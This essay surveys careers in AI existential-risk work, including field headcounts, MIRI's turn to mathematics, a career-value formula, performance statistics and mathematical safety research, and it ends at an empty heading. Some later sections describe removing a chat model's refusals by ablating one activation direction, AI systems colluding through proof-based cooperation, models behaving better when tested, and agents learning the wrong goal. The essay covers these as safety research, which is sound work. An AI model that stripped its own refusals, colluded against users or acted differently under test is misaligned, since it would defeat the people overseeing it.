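# Who should work on AI existential risk: mathematical ability, other skills and career choice

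## The work, the people who do it and the two disputes

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Developers might build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. A small group might use such systems to seize power and keep it, or someone might use them to design a pathogen. A slower possibility is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer control their future. AI safety refers to all work that aims to reduce these risks, including research on the technology and work on the laws and institutions around it.

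Most people who choose a career in AI safety give some version of the argument in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. The argument is that companies are trying to build AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, and they may succeed within a decade. If there is a meaningful chance that this leads to extinction, preventing it is worth a great deal of effort. Few people work on the problem, while the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on climate change. Still, according to the guide, some people who have examined the question seriously remain unconvinced. AI might be easy to steer, slow progress might leave time to fix faults, and rival systems might keep one another in check. Anyone who finds these objections strong has less reason to choose this work, whatever their talents.

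### Kinds of work

Theoretical safety researchers use proofs, formal models or conceptual analysis. They look for a property that a safe system should have, and then for an algorithm that has it or a check that detects it. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* gives as one example the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI to report what it knows even when its trainers could not catch a false answer.

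Empirical safety researchers run experiments on existing models and do a lot of programming. A typical task is to test whether a new model has dangerous capabilities, as the non-profit METR did with OpenAI's GPT-4. 80,000 Hours distinguishes two roles in both kinds of research: leads, who propose projects and set direction, and contributors, who carry out the projects. In empirical work, leads program less than contributors and rely more on research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without guidance.

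Engineering is a separate job at the companies that build the largest models. *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, from the training programme MATS, draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and describes engineers who turn safety ideas into working products. An engineer might have to make a model give fewer harmful answers without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Security staff protect the same systems, for instance by closing off ways to copy the files that hold a trained model.

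AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Someone in governance might write a short brief for a legislator's staff on what a safety test can and cannot detect. MATS says that most of the work is explaining of this kind, in meetings, memos and reports, and that people who do it well can also accept partial wins and build relationships with those who disagree with them. Communications staff address a wider audience, for example by making a video on loss of control for viewers who will never read a research paper.

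That leaves operations and management, which covers contracts, hiring, events, budgets and the supervision of other people's projects. People in the field call those who do this work generalists, a term that also includes recruiters and people who run training programmes. MATS, for example, employs research managers who guide and coordinate the researchers in its fellowship. A fellowship in this field is a programme of some months in which newcomers do a supervised project while possible employers observe them.

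MATS also sorts people in its own way, which the rest of the field has partly adopted. The categories come from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 31 senior researchers, funders and others. An iterator runs experiments quickly within an existing agenda and learns from the results; the main example is Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. A connector creates new agendas by joining theory to experiment, as Paul Christiano has done. An amplifier knows enough of the technical work to be useful in research but does most good by managing, communicating and multiplying what others produce. yams and colleagues meant the types loosely and observed that experienced people tend to acquire the strengths of more than one. None of the three definitions requires mathematics as such. The connector is closest to the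 popular picture of the lone theorist, but most connectors can design and run their own experiments.

### How many people do it

Nobody has taken a proper census of the field. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on technical approaches in 2022. A tally of staff at known organisations in September 2025 came to about 620 full-time workers in technical safety and 490 outside it. Of the technical workers, only about a dozen were at organisations devoted to theory and about 20 at those devoted to AI security, while most of the rest did empirical work. Outside technical safety, about 220 people worked at governance bodies, about 160 in policy and strategy research, and about 80 in advocacy, the nearest category to communications.

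These figures are uncertain. The tally counted people by organisation, so it missed academics whose safety work goes by another name, and it included operations staff in their employers' totals without listing them separately. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, compared with 10 in the tally. The tally included 25 people at a Cambridge centre, where a staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

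The newest estimate, from April 2026, is even rougher. It puts the field at a few thousand researchers, seemingly including those who study policy, and a few hundred people in non-research jobs. The tally had technical staff growing by about 21 per cent a year, which is too slow to bring its total to several thousand in seven months, so the two figures must use different definitions of who counts. The April estimate also came from people who were launching a training programme for generalists and had a reason to emphasise the imbalance. Still, fellowships show a similar pattern. The same people expected about 20 research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026, and about seven fellowships for other kinds of work to train 300. Grantmakers, who decide which projects get money, number perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide.

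### How mathematics came into it

The link with mathematics goes back largely to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and took its present name in early 2013. Until 2004 it consisted of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that keeps humane values as it improves itself. At first the institute looked for programmers. It warned on an early recruiting page that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and said the team would probably work in Java.

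That tone put some people off. In a call for visiting fellows around 2009, SIAI complained that brilliant people had failed to get in touch because they doubted they were good enough. It urged such readers to apply and let the institute decide, because losing a good candidate would be much worse than having to read an extra application.

In 2012 the institute turned to mathematicians. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, argued in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* that much of the work required new mathematics and that the institute should recruit young people. He thought they were more open to radical ideas, less settled in their careers, and better at inventing mathematics because that ability declines with age. The last reason was doubtful. A reader replied with a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which found that mathematicians' output peaked around the age of thirty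 but the average quality of each contribution did not vary with age. Muehlhauser's plans included a summer programme for mathematically gifted school pupils, costing roughly $30,000, and free chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction for leading mathematics departments, where it already had many readers. He also told a young programmer in the comments that the institute needed plenty of help from people who were not elite mathematicians.

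In a companion piece, *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that members of the central team would have to be altruistic, trustworthy, determined and unusually rational, and have mathematical skill "probably at the IMO medal-winning level" (the IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad for school pupils). He conceded that the number of such people on Earth might be close to zero, so the institute would have to develop some. Because mathematical ability seemed harder to train than the other qualities, he proposed to select for it first and teach AI risk and rationality afterwards. One reader, who had a medal from a science olympiad, objected that such contests miss many able people and don't measure character. Another asked who would catch the mistakes of a team's only philosopher if everyone else on it was a mathematician, which was a good question because much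 of the subject was still philosophy.

The slogan dates from January 2013. In *Course recommendations for friendliness* (2013), Louie Helm told aspiring researchers that Friendly AI was "mostly a math problem", though Helm had once assumed it was a programming problem, and recommended that they study logic, set theory and computability. A colleague explained in the comments that most of the open problems were still philosophical and had to be restated as mathematics and solved, so the institute was not yet looking for great programmers.

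One problem had already moved from philosophy to mathematics in this way. Suppose that an AI acts only when it can prove an action safe, and that it must decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. Löb's theorem blocks the natural argument for building it, which is that whatever the successor proves will be true, so its actions will be safe. The theorem shows that if a formal system of the usual kind can prove the statement "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this statement for every P, so an AI that reasons within it cannot use the argument to approve a successor with the same axioms. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

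By April the institute had reorganised itself around such problems. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics. It doubted that further outreach was worth much, and thought that Oxford and Cambridge could do it with more prestige. Mathematics, however, could attract outsiders, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without accepting any claim about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on one draft result within hours.

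According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, its five workshops that year drew 35 researchers, nine of them with doctorates in mathematics, and led to about as much published research as the previous twelve years combined. But they prompted less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. He also came to doubt part of the plan, because people who treated the problems as pure mathematics could work all day on something very close to the subject and produce nothing useful to it. Staff to run the institute were easier to find than researchers, and at the end of the year it had four of them and one full-time researcher. Employers in the field now report that researchers are easier to find than staff to run their organizations.

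MIRI was still recruiting mathematicians in 2014. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) raised the possibility of cash prizes and advertisements in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society, and MIRI described its research as "primarily in mathematics" in a study guide from the same period. It gave up this line of research in 2024 and turned to advocacy.

### What people disagree about

Personal fit means how well a person would do in a given job, compared with others who do it. Advisers also use the term counterfactual impact for the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. A good worker who displaces an equally good one has little counterfactual impact. A related term is comparative advantage, which a person has in a job if they would give up less than other people by doing it instead of their other options. A strong mathematician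 whose management skills are even rarer may do more good by managing.

People disagree about how much weight to give personal fit against the importance of the problem. Some think aptitude should decide, so a person with no gift for the work should leave AI risk to others, however grave it is. Others answer that if extinction is at stake, even a middling contribution may do more good than an excellent one elsewhere. 80,000 Hours accepts that some people are far better suited to other problems, but tells most readers of its guide that they "should seriously consider dropping what they're doing" to help with AI. The answer depends largely on how much people differ in what they achieve in the same job, compared with how much problems differ in the value of solving them, and nobody has measured this comparison well.

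A separate dispute concerns outreach, meaning efforts to interest people in AI risk, whether to recruit them or to win their political support. One side thinks recruiters appeal too much to non-specialists. It argues that few people can do the hardest research, and that each wave of newcomers understands the risk less well than the last and is more likely to make it worse. Technically talented people can make it worse too. In 2026 one mathematician complained that leading colleagues were joining OpenAI without having thought about extinction for five minutes. The other side thinks recruiters appeal too little to non-specialists, because the field has plenty of ideas but too few people to manage projects, persuade governments and run organisations.

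A person's position in one dispute doesn't determine their position in the other. Someone who thinks aptitude should decide may still want wide recruitment, since the field needs many different aptitudes. Someone who puts AI risk above every other problem may want very few recruits because they fear the harm the wrong ones would do.

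## Weighing the importance of the problem against personal fit

Those who want aptitude to decide a career and those who want the problem to decide it disagree mostly about the size of a few quantities. One way to write these down is

V = w × p × (q − r).

V is the good a person can expect to do by trying for a post, w is the value of one unit of output in the field, and p is the chance of getting the post. In the post, q is the person's output and r is the output of whoever would hold it otherwise. The bracket is counterfactual impact measured in output, and multiplying by w turns it into value. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives a similar rule of thumb, advising readers to start with the role where their value to the employer most exceeds that of the next-best candidate.

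Suppose a graduate who is good at mathematics is choosing between a job in AI safety and one in another field. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| Post | w | p | q | r | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Another field | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| AI safety, if the post would otherwise stay empty | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In this example, a unit of AI safety work is worth ten times as much as a unit of work in the other field, but the graduate can expect to do over three times as much good in the other field. This is mainly because the graduate is eighteen times as likely to get the post there (p). The graduate's lead over the person who would otherwise do the job is also twice as large there, even though the graduate is only slightly better in that field than in AI safety (1.2 against 1).

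If the employer would otherwise leave the AI post empty, r is zero and the AI option is worth more. Usually nobody knows whether the post would stay empty. If the chance that it would is s, the AI option is worth 0.1 + 0.4s, which exceeds 0.36 when s is above 65 per cent. The two options are also equal if the graduate's chance of getting the AI post rises from 5 to 18 per cent. So the case for leaving AI risk to others depends on more than low ability. A mediocre worker in a post nobody else would fill can do more good than an excellent worker who was only slightly better than another excellent candidate.

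### What the formula leaves out

Most people can apply for one post and fall back on the other, which the table does not take into account. If the graduate gets the AI post, it is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2. If not, the graduate can still try for the other post, worth 0.36. Applying for both in that order gives 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.442, compared with 0.36 for the other post alone. The graduate therefore has good reason to apply for the AI post despite its low score, though not to give up the other career for it. The attempt is worthwhile as long as it sacrifices less than the difference, 0.082, which is a little under a quarter of the other post's value. A few weekends on an application would sacrifice far less than that, but several years of retraining might not.

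The formula also leaves out what happens to the person who would otherwise have got the post. If they take another useful job, their work there counts towards the good done, so even a fully replaceable worker may achieve something by taking the post. But *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that if the two are equally suitable, the one who takes the post may mostly be advancing the other's priorities. *Hiring: avoid the candidate bystander effect* raises the worse possibility that the runner-up goes off to make AI more capable, and a candidate with an offer can hardly find out whether that will happen.

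Learning is also missing, since a first job may produce little and still raise q for decades. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a 2026 interview with the organization that someone with ten years in government might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate. The difference q − r can also be negative, either because the person does the job worse than the substitute would or because the work itself adds to the risk.

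### The next-best candidate

People have often misused the idea behind r. Some readers of 80,000 Hours concluded from it that working for a good organisation achieves almost nothing because somebody else would do the job. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology for encouraging this view and for perhaps putting people off jobs in which they would have done a lot of good. A substitute makes a person's true effect smaller than it looks, but half of a large effect is still large. Employers often fail to fill skilled posts when their first choice says no. 80,000 Hours recommends that candidates ask employers what they would do if turned down.

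The best applicant can be hard to replace even when many people apply. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) simulated random pools of applicants and compared the best with the second best. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between them shrank as the pool grew and levelled off at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of ability is normal and a few people can be far ahead of everyone else, the gap grew with the pool if the spread was wide enough. Competition lowers p for everybody, but it may increase q − r for the person who gets the offer.

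This is less comforting for people near the cut-off. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Someone who takes the last of ten places on a fellowship is probably displacing someone almost as good. The model also assumes that employers rank applicants correctly, and adding errors of judgement made the gaps smaller.

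A little evidence comes from employers. In a survey, leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, estimated how much more their first-choice hire was worth than their second. The median answers were $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. One critic calculated that the gap was about a third of the post's total value and thought it too large. Only seven people reportedly answered, and they were comparing colleagues they had seen at work with runners-up they had not. Even if the estimate is right, a gap of a third raises the figure for the AI post in the example only from 0.1 to 0.17.

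### Comparative advantage

The formula applies to one person at a time. When a group has to divide jobs among its members, such as one researcher job and one policy adviser job between two people, the best arrangement can put someone in the job they are worse at.

| | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, and she is better at research than at policy. If she does research and Ben does policy, they produce 10 + 2 = 12. If they swap, they produce 8 + 6 = 14. Ana would produce 2 less in policy than in research, while Ben would produce 4 less, so Ana has a comparative advantage in policy.

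The example depends on there being only one post of each kind. If the group could use two researchers equally well, both should do research, for a total of 16. It also depends on Ben being willing to adapt. If he insists on policy and a second policy adviser would add nothing, Ana should go back to research. 80,000 Hours concludes that comparative advantage matters when people coordinate closely to fill a limited number of posts, and that otherwise each person should choose the option that has the most impact considered on its own. Todd once used the idea to divide work with a friend, Matt, when both were considering either running 80,000 Hours or earning money to fund it. Todd was the better manager and Matt had the higher earning potential, so Todd became chief executive, even though he might have done more good by earning if Matt had not been available.

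Such clear cases are unusual. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* says that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. Applying it requires knowing how good other people are at all of their options, which is much harder than judging your own performance in one field. People also tend to compare themselves with the wrong group. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of someone who thinks their friends are better at starting projects. Starting projects may still be that person's comparative advantage, because few people outside their circle are able and willing to do it.

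Mathematicians can make this mistake by underrating a rare skill because they are surrounded by Olympiad medallists, or by overrating it because they are used to being the best in the room. In about 2018, 80,000 Hours had the impression that mathematics, programming and philosophy skills were relatively common in effective altruism, while operations skills were scarce compared with the need for them. That impression may be out of date.

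### How much people differ in the same job

The calculation depends on how widely q varies. In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed research on jobs from delivering mail to founding companies to find out how heavy-tailed performance is, meaning how much of the total comes from a few top performers. They also separated what people achieved from what could have been predicted beforehand, since only the predictable part helps someone choose a career.

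The table gives some of their figures for past performance as multiples of the median person's performance. A person at the 90th percentile does better than 90 per cent of the group.

| Measure | 80th percentile | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Output in moderately complex jobs, such as cook | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
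| Papers written by a scientist over a career | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Citations to a scientist over a career | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction list, among successful authors | 2.1 | 3.8 | 26 |

The best cooks produce less than twice as much as a typical cook, but the most cited scientists receive several times as many citations as a typical scientist. Start-ups are even more unequal, with the top 1 per cent of companies backed by the investor Y Combinator accounting for more than four-fifths of the total value. Daniel and Todd also write that the top 1 per cent of cooks produce 3.7 per cent of all output, but this seems to be a mistake, because the spread they report for cooks implies about half that. Ordinary jobs therefore differ from science by more than the review suggests.

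Some of the spread is luck. Daniel and Todd rely on a 2016 study of physicists by Sinatra and colleagues, who modelled the citations of each paper as the scientist's ability multiplied by a random factor. Luck explained most of the difference between single papers. Over a career it largely averaged out, and ability explained most of the difference in total citations. But the physicists at the 99th percentile of ability were only 2.9 times as able as the median, a much smaller gap than in citations. The study also covered only people who had published at least ten papers over at least twenty years. It left out anyone who tried physics and gave up, and a newcomer to AI safety risks doing the same.

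Mathematics is a rare field in which performance at school age predicts later success. According to a 2018 study by Agarwal and Gaulé, each additional point scored at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.5 per cent more citations in later life. If those percentages compound, someone who scored ten points more could expect about 55 per cent more citations. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the tenfold differences people often quote. The study measured success in mathematics, and success in AI safety may depend on other things.

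In the forum discussion of *How much does performance differ between people?*, several readers objected to the review. One pointed out that bestselling authors compete in a market where the winner takes most of the sales, so a slightly better book can sell many times as many copies. Citations work similarly, because people cite the paper that everyone else cites. Another reader warned against relying on the word "log-normal", because the top 1 per cent may account for only 1.3 per cent of the total in a log-normal distribution with a small spread, but more than 9 per cent in one with a large spread. Others wondered whether the most cited scientist contributes so much more than a good colleague whose work that scientist built on.

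Daniel and Todd accepted much of this. They call their review shallow and say the work left them slightly less confident that extreme, predictable differences are widespread. Their best guess is still that such differences are common in complex work whose results can spread without limit, and they find the clearest evidence in science. More recently, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis studied fighter pilots, grant-winning academics and Olympic athletes in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026). They describe heavy-tailed success as common, but say it is unclear when it reflects accumulated skill and when runaway dominance by those already ahead.

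If q is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, a small improvement in fit can justify changing careers. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) says that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th in a field like research could multiply a person's expected output several times. That looks too strong, because in the citation figures, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th increases citations by about half, and moving to the 95th roughly doubles them. Even moving from the median to the 99th percentile multiplies citations by 7.5, which would not make up for a tenfold difference in w if nothing else changed.

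w may vary even more from problem to problem, but nobody has good data on it. If some problems are hundreds of times more valuable to work on than others, choosing the right one matters more than almost any difference in fit. But w has to be the value of an additional unit of output. If a few people produce most of the important results, the average value of work in a field can be high while one more competent paper adds very little. Someone who estimates w from the importance of the whole field will then overestimate what they can contribute.

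### Four views

Some people think everyone should work on the most important problem unless their fit for something else is much better. They argue that nobody knows whether they would be very good at a job until they try it, so a person should start with the work that would do the most good if they turned out to be good at it, and move down the list as evidence comes in. One advocate of this view put technical AI safety research at the top and urged most people early in their careers to try it for a few months. The same advocate thought many students made the mistake of ruling it out because they saw cleverer people already doing it, and chose something that gave them higher status among their friends.

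In May 2023 this advocate withdrew the conclusion and advised most people early in their careers to try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had exceptional talent for technical research or were an unusually good fit for something else. The advocate still defended the reasoning about fit, but governance had come to look more tractable and technical research less so. This changed w in the formula, not anyone's abilities. The argument can justify trying the work for a few months, which can also show people whether they like it. It is a poor basis for years of specialised study, because the ranking may change again before they finish.

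For most people, q may also be close to zero. Some researchers think that only a few people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann can solve the central theoretical problems, and that others would get in the way. On that view, a very good mathematician may contribute nothing to theory, however important it is. Researchers who rely on experiments and engineering tend to disagree, and think the field can use many people who are very able but not at von Neumann's level.

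Others hold that nearly everyone who cares about the long-term future can find a role in AI. They say the field can use project managers, coaches, designers, fundraisers and novelists, and that even most biologists should consider switching. Todd also stressed the range of work in the 2026 interview, and said that some people move into such roles within a couple of months. One example was Jess Whittlestone, who had wanted to continue in the philosophy of mind but went into evidence-based policy, then moved to AI policy and came to find it very interesting.

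The wide range of jobs shows that a lack of mathematical ability rules few people out, but not that a given person would get one of the jobs or do it better than the next candidate. The gap between AI and other risks is also smaller than this view requires. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that AI is about three times as likely as biological risks to cause human extinction. If the value of work on each were proportional to the risk, someone three times as productive in biosecurity would do as much good by staying there. Among scientists with long careers, the person at the 90th percentile already has three times as many citations as the median. Supporters of the view answer that Ord greatly overestimates the biological risk. If they are right, a person would need a much larger advantage in biosecurity to justify staying there.

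Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023) that people are "generally far better at their jobs than they are at anything else". Karnofsky was comparing a full-time job with other ways of helping, not arguing that a teacher should remain a teacher, and went on to list jobs that might reduce AI risk. The stronger claim, that people do best in the profession they already have, still has some force, because experience raises q and changing careers wastes part of that experience. How much is wasted depends on the move. An accountant loses very little by joining an AI safety organisation as an accountant, but a lot by retraining as a theorist.

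Karnofsky also advised people not to rush into a job that suits them only moderately and, if necessary, to build skills outside AI until a very good fit comes along. This advice is harder to follow if powerful AI may arrive soon. In one rough model, such AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year and makes all later work pointless, while a worker's productivity grows by 30 per cent a year up to a ceiling. In the model, delaying a career by a year reduces its total impact by between 6 and 7 per cent. A year of study would be worth it if it made the person about 7 per cent more productive from then on, which is plausible for a student but less so for someone with twenty years' experience.

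The last view is that it is fine not to go into AI. An organiser of effective altruism events in San Francisco argued this after meeting graduates who felt they had to explain, when introducing themselves, why they were not working on AI. The organiser said the movement needs people who know manufacturing, agriculture or infrastructure well enough to notice important problems there. Probably only a small minority of students have a comparative advantage in AI, and the others risk burning out in a field they entered out of duty.

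One critic replied that it is fine for some people to stay out, but that anyone trying to do as much good as possible should have a reason. A good reason might be that a person can achieve a hundred times as much in biosecurity and thinks that problem is a twentieth as important, so they would do five times as much good there as in AI. Other participants disliked the demand for reasons, saying that people who work on AI do not have to explain why they are not doing something else, and that social pressure drives away thoughtful sceptics. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since a career can be acceptable without being the one that does the most good. The formula also does not measure what a person owes to others.

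### Doubts about the risk

Someone should use a lower w if they doubt that AI threatens human survival, or if they accept the danger but doubt that any available work will reduce it. In the example, the AI post that would otherwise stay empty is worth 0.5 when w is 10. It is worth less than the other post once w drops below 7.2, so a fairly mild doubt is enough to reverse the result.

How much this doubt matters depends on the initial value of w. Suppose a person thinks there is a one in ten chance that the arguments about AI risk are right, and that the work is worthless otherwise. An initial w of 10 then falls to 1, and even the empty post is worth only 0.05. But some people who worry about extinction would start with a w of 1,000 or more. A w of 1,000 falls to 100, which makes the AI post worth 1 even with a good substitute available, almost three times as much as the post in the other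 field. Two equally sceptical people can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how bad extinction would be.

Some participants add that sceptics have a duty to publish their objections, since much money and effort depends on whether the arguments are right. Another asked whether people who are unconvinced by work on global health have the same duty. Someone making a career decision only needs to choose a value of w that they believe. Newcomers often adopt the value held by people around them, and a graduate who does this may give up a good career because of a number they have never examined.

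## Which safety research uses advanced mathematics

Most technical work on AI safety needs no more mathematics than a science or engineering degree provides. Research-level mathematics matters in a small part of the field, which includes the theory of how AI systems learn, attempts to guarantee safety by proof, and the study of agents that reason about one another. In the 2025 tally, few technical workers belonged to organisations devoted to theory, though theorists also work elsewhere. The table roughly shows what each kind of work requires.

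| Kind of work | Mathematics in regular use |
|---|---|
| Engineering and most security work | Whatever the programming requires |
| Experiments on existing models | Linear algebra, probability, statistics |
| Theory of learning | Graduate-level probability and analysis, sometimes algebraic geometry |
| Guarantees by proof | Logic and the methods for checking proofs by computer |
| Theory of agents and cooperation | Logic, game theory, probability |

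### What mathematicians could work on

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians into the field and sorts its open questions by branch of mathematics, so that readers can find problems in their own specialty. The four groups are logic and game theory, probability and causality, algebra, and analysis and geometry.

Some researchers use logic and game theory to study when AI systems will cooperate. Suppose two programs read each other's code and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. FairBot, a program that Barász, Christiano and colleagues described in 2014, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first, and the reason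 is Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The programs' formal system can prove this, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem it then proves P itself, and both programs cooperate. The theorem that stopped an AI from approving its successor in MIRI's problem therefore lets programs cooperate here, though it might also let AI systems collude against the people who use them.

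In probability, mathematicians ask what an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs. Suppose an AI doctor can choose between two treatments. Treatment A works only on patients who have a hidden condition, and B only on those who don't. An experimenter varies the share of patients with the condition, tells the AI the share, and sees when it changes its choice. If it switches from B to A at 40 per cent, it must believe A is 1.5 times as effective as B, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. Richens and Everitt proved a general version of this result, in which the behaviour of an agent that does well under a wide enough range of such changes reveals an approximately correct model of cause and effect. The method requires the experimenter to know what the agent wants. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both its goals and its beliefs from behaviour alone.

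The algebraic questions concern how AI systems store concepts. Most current systems are neural networks, which turn an input into a list of numbers and transform the list layer by layer. These numbers, called activations, form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, yet the network seems to represent millions of concepts. One hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction and the directions are not quite perpendicular. In a plane, for example, five directions can be arranged like the spokes of a pentagon. If two neighbouring concepts are active at once, reading off one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1, which is tolerable as long as few concepts are active together. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have tools that search for such directions. They don't yet know when these tools find the directions a network really uses and when they merge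 two concepts that often occur together.

Many settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. Singular learning theory uses analysis and geometry to measure the room around each solution, meaning the volume of nearby settings that fit almost as well. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², the settings with an error below 0.0001 fill a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If its error is a²b², the error is small whenever either weight is close to zero, and the area is about 0.22, roughly 700 times as large. Sumio Watanabe proved that an idealised learner, which weighs every setting by how well it fits, comes to favour the solutions with the most room. Ordinary training doesn't work like this, and mathematicians would like to know whether it favours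 the same solutions.

### The coin problem

One of the eight open problems in Levine's paper stems from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still played skilfully but went right anyway, because it had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin.

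Levine reduces the game to a line on which the agent steps left or right. A small neural network learns to imitate perfect play from examples, and in a fraction ε of the training episodes the coin lies in a random place. The problem is to find the probability that the trained agent goes right when the coin is on its left.

Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which changes them step by step to reduce the error. The probability in the question is over these random starting weights. The answer may also depend on ε, the network's width (the number of units in its middle layer), and the encoding (how the programmer writes a position as numbers).

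The simplest case has no middle layer. Suppose the programmer describes a position by two numbers. The first is always 1, and the second is a if the coin is on the right and −a if it is on the left, where a is a positive number the programmer chooses. The network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies the first number by w₁ and the second by w₂, adds the results, and goes right if the total is positive.

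Let ε be zero, so that the coin is always on the right in training. The total is then w₁ + aw₂, and going right is always correct, so training keeps raising the total. It does this by adding some amount t to w₁ and a times that amount to w₂. With the coin on the left, the total after training is

(w₁ + t) − a(w₂ + at) = (w₁ − aw₂) + t(1 − a²).

The first bracket contains only the random starting weights and stays fixed, while t grows for as long as training continues. So the agent ends up going right if a is less than 1 and going to the coin if a is more than 1. The random start matters only if a is exactly 1. The programmer's seemingly trivial choice of scale therefore determines which goal the agent appears to have.

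Now suppose the coin is sometimes on the left in training. If a is below 1, this simple network first learns to go right, but each episode with the coin on the left then counts as an error, and the network eventually learns to follow the coin. This takes longer when such episodes are rarer.

A middle layer makes the problem much harder. In a common design, each unit in that layer adds up the inputs with its own weights and switches off if the total is negative. Training changes only the units that are on. In the earlier case where ε is zero and a is more than 1, the units that training has strengthened all switch off once the coin is on the left. The agent's decision then depends on units that were off at the end of training, and their behavior depends on their random starting weights. In the full problem, the agent also sees many positions on the line, and different positions switch different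 units on and off as training proceeds. Solving the problem would require tracking these changes, finding which starting weights lead to an agent that goes right, and calculating how likely those weights are. Levine listed the problem as open for every value of ε, even for a network with two units in its middle layer.

A formula would show how many varied episodes make the wrong goal unlikely and whether a wider network helps. Researchers could then test whether the same pattern appears in networks too large for the theory to cover. A company could not use the formula to find out whether its language model has learned the wrong goal. In the coin problem, the researcher knows both candidate goals beforehand, but nobody can list the countless goals that may fit a language model's training.

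Fuller versions of Levine's problems are in a public repository, Math for AI Safety (MAIS). Anthropic's model Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems overnight in July 2026. Levine had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check which of them were really open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and started the collection with those that passed. Sol also found a gap in a published proof about FairBots that search only for short proofs, and Andrew Critch, who wrote the proof, then corrected the theorem. The problems are a good way for a mathematician to get into the subject, but a problem's inclusion is weak evidence that it matters for safety, since a language model did much of the selection.

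### What experimenters need

Empirical research usually needs much simpler mathematics. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied why chat models refuse some requests, and found that in several models refusal depends on a single direction in the space of activations. To find a direction of this kind, a researcher can average the activations for requests that the model refuses, do the same for requests that it answers, and subtract one average from the other. Call the result r, scaled to length one. If h is the list of activations for a new request, the researcher replaces it with

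h − (h·r)r,

which removes the part of h that points along r. If the model then stops refusing, the direction plays a causal part in refusal and isn't merely correlated with it. The formula is first-year linear algebra. The difficult part is choosing the right requests, writing code that works on a large model, and ruling out other explanations, for instance that the change has simply damaged the model. ARENA, a course that Levine recommends for the engineering side of the field, teaches skills of this kind.

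Experimenters also need enough statistics to know what a test can show. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent tests, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about three times in 10,000 under the same conditions. That may not be good enough, because a failure that occurs once in a million requests has a 99 per cent chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would happen about a thousand times a day in a service that handled a billion requests daily. The result would be even less informative if the model recognised tests and behaved better in them.

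### Programmes that employ mathematicians

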